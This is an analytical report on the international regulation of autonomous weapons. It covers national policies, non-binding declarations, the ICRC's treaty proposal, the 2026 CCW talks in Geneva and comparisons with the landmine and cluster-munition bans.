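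Article 36 is formally stricter than the directive for a government that is losing a war. It has no waiver for urgent need, and a state that tries to leave the Protocol during a war remains bound until the war ends. But the government's own lawyers would do the review in secret, and the article doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so a frightened government could comply with a very short review.

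### Britain's and China's policies

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "appropriate human oversight" in its current instructions on AI, and its broader policy calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. "Context-appropriate" leaves the ministry about as much freedom as "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon, although the British policy sounds stricter. Ministers can change the policy without a vote in Parliament, but Britain has joined the Protocol, so Article 36 applies to its weapons.

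Britain's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can strike faster. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under Britain's plans, and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The ministry has acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State, in which British aircraft dropped thousands of bombs and missiles. If it can't count the civilians its pilots kill, it will struggle to notice when software increases civilian deaths.

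In a 2022 paper to the United Nations, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills regardless of the target or circumstances, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Outside analysts usually read the paper to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, in which case almost no weapons are. The drones that Ukraine tested near Bakhmut killed without supervision and couldn't be recalled, but they would probably be acceptable because there is no sign that they learned in flight. A timer that switches a weapon off might also make it acceptable.

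China would have little reason to break this rule even if it were losing a war, since few armies would want a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and might hit their own side. China has also called more generally for human control in official statements, but it has published nothing as detailed as the American directive, so outsiders can't tell what its officers must do before they use an autonomous weapon.

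### Declarations without legal force

In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which asks governments to carry out legal reviews, test their systems, train operators to resist automation bias and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that commitment from the text it opened for signature in November 2023.

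A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in the Netherlands the same month. None of the documents from these summits is legally binding either.

| Summit | Governments that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Signed | Did not sign |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | Did not sign | Did not sign |

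The hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, and Israel attended but did not sign. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among those that signed in A Coruña. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because each wants limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not.

These declarations would not bind a government that was losing a war. The United States and China both signed the first one and refused to sign the latest, although neither faced defeat. In peacetime, the declarations can still help armies share testing methods and may embarrass a government that ignores them, but embarrassment would matter little to leaders who feared for their country's survival.

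### Do armies need binding rules?

Defenders of internal rules reply that commanders want predictable weapons anyway, because an unpredictable one can kill their own troops. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that rushing the new directive could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). Soldiers also know how easily people make such mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He approved shooting at what turned out to be the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software might have noticed the contradictions but should not make the decision in close combat.

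Defenders of these rules have some evidence. Ukraine has so far kept its ban on autonomous targeting of people while fighting for survival. If a war goes badly, a waiver can let a new drone skip its review, but the army still benefits from the years it spent testing older weapons before the war.

But commanders who want to protect their own troops have little reason to fix mistakes that kill only civilians. Governments also loosen rules when they are not close to defeat. In 2022 President Biden barred the United States from giving other countries anti-personnel mines for use in war. In November 2024 he agreed to send them to Ukraine because Russia was gaining ground against an ally.

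Rules are likely to loosen in a crisis, so much of their value comes from the work they require beforehand. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The cut may do more damage than the waiver because it would reduce testing in peacetime, when there is still time to do it properly.

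## The Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to loosen than a national directive, which a government can change on its own. Since 2013 states have discussed rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026, after an all-night session in Geneva, they agreed to spend two more years writing a text, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

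### From the first talks to the 2026 deadline

The CCW works through protocols, separate agreements that each cover one kind of weapon. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army depended on them, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. Members have adopted only one protocol since, in 2003, and it mostly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

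The talks on autonomous weapons began with informal meetings. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which state that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles are not binding and don't define an autonomous weapon. In their 2023 mandate, the members asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts therefore had to draft the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be a treaty.

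The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so a few opponents can't block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. That year Secretary-General António Guterres also asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW members to start negotiating an instrument, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States had supported the 2023 resolution but voted against this one, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

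### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has proposed a treaty with two parts. The first would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand or explain, such as a drone that keeps learning after launch and changes what it attacks. The other is autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. A tank stays a military target until it is destroyed or abandoned, but a soldier stops being one after surrendering or being badly wounded, and software may not detect that. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine decide to kill a person.

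The second part would restrict all other autonomous weapons in four ways:

- **Target:** they could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers. The law lets armies attack a house if snipers are using it, but a drone that recognises houses can't easily tell which ones contain snipers.
- **Place:** armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
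- **Duration and scale:** armies would have to limit how long they operate, how large an area they search and how many attacks they make.
- **Supervision:** a person would have to be able to step in and switch them off in time.

The proposal would affect the systems used in recent wars very differently.

| System | Likely result under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed, if the crew can stop it and no civilians are at risk |
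| Israel's Harpy drone, which attacks radars | Permitted target, but limits on area and time, and someone must be able to call it off |
| Ukraine's ten drones near Bakhmut | Banned, because they attacked people |
| Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia | Use prohibited, because a propane tank is not military by nature and civilians were nearby |
| Lavender and Maven | Not covered, because they only propose targets |

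These rules would be easier to check than proportionality. Lawyers can argue for years about whether twenty deaths were excessive, but if investigators recovered a drone's software and found a target category called "person", the breach would be fairly clear.

The ICRC's proposed rules would also be hard for an army at war to follow. A drone can't meet the supervision rule once jamming has cut its link to its operator. Much of the fighting in Ukraine is against infantry in trenches, whom autonomous weapons couldn't target under the ban on attacking people. "Unpredictable" is hard to define too, because every weapon sometimes fails and the ICRC doesn't say what error rate would make one unpredictable. States would probably have to judge their own weapons, much as they do in legal reviews now.

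### Human control in the experts' report

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC had urged states not to weaken or narrow the draft definition, which it called the foundation for everything else.

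The experts did change some of the wording. In December 2025, their draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still described a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. The final report refers only to parts "operating together". The chair said that the two phrases meant the same thing. Aurel Sari disagrees in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A launcher is integrated with its missile because the missile can't fly without it. In a modern network, however, different sensors may find targets on different days, and under the new wording any of them could count as part of the weapon. Sari thinks that such sensors might then need an Article 36 legal review too.

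On that reading, a program like Maven could become part of an autonomous weapon if it sent targets straight to a drone that attacked without human approval. As long as a person approves each attack, the program stays outside the definition, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds. The talks therefore largely leave out decision-support systems, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could be in force for years without affecting Maven or Lavender. Yet armies used both programs in campaigns that killed far more civilians than any known attack by an autonomous weapon. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's legal team on warfare, wants limits on decision-support systems as well. He told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that tired soldiers under stress are especially likely to trust them.

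When the last session began, the draft still lacked the two main additions the ICRC wanted. According to a summary of its proposals, the ICRC was still asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature. During the session, American and Russian diplomats deleted or weakened provisions that most states supported, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Human Rights Watch thought the final report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

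The experts had also tried to find a treaty standard for human control. Campaigners and the ICRC want "meaningful human control". The draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. That wording combines "judgment", the term the Pentagon prefers, with the campaigners' "control". The final report still refers to both judgment and control. But according to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that these references created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use.

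Türkiye's second point is reasonable, since nobody controls an artillery shell in flight. If a jammed drone can't take orders, people have to control it before launch by choosing what it will search for, where and for how long. A treaty that required "meaningful" control without defining it would leave each army to decide how much is enough, as the Pentagon already does with "appropriate" judgment. The ICRC's restrictions would do more, because they specify what a commander must control.

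### The last night in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference, which would decide what to do with the experts' report, began on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, had offered a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

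The week before the conference, Russia refused to approve the agenda at two smaller CCW meetings unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Its main target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Even the United States, Russia's ally on the main question, objected to these conditions. Both meetings ended without an approved agenda, and Russia blocked the agenda again on the first day of the conference.

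The fullest public account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral source, but he quotes the successive drafts.

| When | Wording on the table | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Talks aimed at binding law |
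| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Nothing settled |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | A treaty, but with few new rules |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Possibly some binding rules |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Some limits, with their legal force undecided |
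| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions | A text of some kind |

The conference was due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday, but the talks on a binding mandate continued until they failed just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In the extra hours, supporters of a treaty made nearly all the concessions. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

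Under the final mandate, the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist, and the members must also agree on that by consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore block the text in the expert group, or later stop it from becoming binding.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". That description is generous but not absurd, since the 2023 mandate was only for "elements of an instrument" and the new one is for the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the result but conceded that people could view it pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres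 leaves office at the end of the year without the treaty he wanted.

Requiring consensus makes failure likely even without a determined opponent. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold cites, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into a requirement that states can exploit. A country that wants no rules can block them by continuing to object, while its opponents need some result from the talks. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on the last evening, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

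### Where governments stand

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that Jurist describes as "supporting or open to" negotiating a legally binding instrument. The coalition's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a little stronger than that. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its members. The 163 countries that voted yes in October called for an "instrument", which could be voluntary. In the same month, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, joined an Irish-led call for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

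The United States prefers voluntary standards and wants each state to apply the law of war to its own weapons. Russia says existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposes binding rules. All three have used AI in recent wars or are building autonomous weapons, so new limits would restrict them more than they would restrict most of the 98 states.

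China has taken a position between the two camps. In 2018 it said it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It later defined the unacceptable weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. It was not among the five states that voted no in October. China can therefore appear more willing than the United States to accept limits without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

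Ukraine has reasons both to support and to oppose a treaty. Its civilians are among the likely victims of Russian autonomous drones, but it is testing its own and may relax its ban on letting them target people. If Ukraine obeyed a treaty that Russia refused to join, the treaty would restrict Ukraine's drones but not Russia's. Ukraine abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution and did not vote against the one in October 2026.

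In a poll by Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents favoured one. But Horowitz's experiments suggest that such public support might not last through a war in which autonomous weapons could protect a country's own troops.

### Is existing law enough?

Both sides agree that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to autonomous weapons. Gisel told Gault that humanitarian law covers all weapons, including future ones. Opponents of a treaty conclude that no new law is needed, since a commander who launches an indiscriminate drone already breaks the law. New rules could also quickly become outdated, or ban machines that turn out, as Heller expects, to follow the law better than soldiers do.

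Supporters of new rules usually reply that existing law was written for human decisions. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters that they see gaps in accountability because the law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. This argument is only partly convincing, because a state remains responsible for what its armed forces do with a machine.

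Having to judge civilian harm before the target is found is a bigger problem than accountability. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to find and attack a rocket launcher somewhere in a 20-square-kilometre area. There is an 80 per cent chance that it will find one in an empty field and kill no civilians, and a 20 per cent chance that it will find one beside an apartment block and kill 30. The expected toll at launch is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6 civilians. A commander might consider six deaths proportionate to destroying a launcher but would never approve killing 30. A pilot watching the video could attack in the field and hold off beside the apartments, whereas the drone will attack in either place.

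Additional Protocol I does not specify whether the commander may rely on the average. A careful lawyer would probably insist on a smaller search area, but a lawyer under pressure could accept the six. The ICRC's rule would settle the matter by keeping the drone out of areas with civilians. Existing law is enough to condemn the worst uses, but it gives commanders little guidance on cases like this one.

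Opponents are right that a new treaty would not fix weak enforcement. The UN mission found that the United States had broken existing law at Minab, and the US government has not published its own inquiry. A treaty would still affect what armies do long before any case reaches a court. Engineers can build a time limit or a list of permitted targets into a drone, but they can't program it to avoid "excessive" harm unless someone first decides what that means.

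### Landmines and cluster munitions

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, said before the conference that countries should prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, according to Løvold. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to write a ban of their own, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill people who find them. After CCW members refused to negotiate on these weapons in 2006, Norway likewise invited willing states to write a ban, which governments signed in 2008.

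The landmine precedent is fairly close, because an anti-personnel mine is in effect a very simple autonomous weapon that targets people. It goes off when someone steps on it, without anyone choosing the victim.

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by wars fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Large clearance programmes and the end of several wars also contributed, and new wars have since pushed the number above 6,000 a year. In 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying all their declared stocks. Britain, France and Germany had stocks of both weapons and gave them up under the treaties.

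The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran joined neither treaty. The treaties still had some effect in countries that had not joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, partly because the political climate had made them difficult to sell. A ban can thus create pressure against a weapon even in a country that refuses to sign. But this pressure weakened during the war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine both used cluster munitions, and in 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukraine from its old stocks.

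The same war led several countries to leave weapons treaties. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all citing the threat from Russia. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty doesn't allow suspension and a member that withdraws during a war stays bound until the war ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, remains a member.

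The five that left were only about 3 per cent of the landmine treaty's members, but they included most of the members that might soon need mines against an invading army. They left legally and in peacetime, after giving six months' notice. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also risk losing the members most likely to need the weapons, and the risk would probably be greater. Many armies saw landmines as old-fashioned by 1997, but they now see autonomy as the future. Rearming would also be quicker, because a country that has destroyed its mines must make or buy new ones, while it could reinstall deleted software in a day.

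A ban outside the CCW would still affect European and Asian companies that build autonomous weapons in countries likely to join, and the armies that buy from them. It would do much less to protect civilians in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran, because Russia, Israel and the United States would almost certainly refuse to sign.

The General Assembly offers a middle course. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020.
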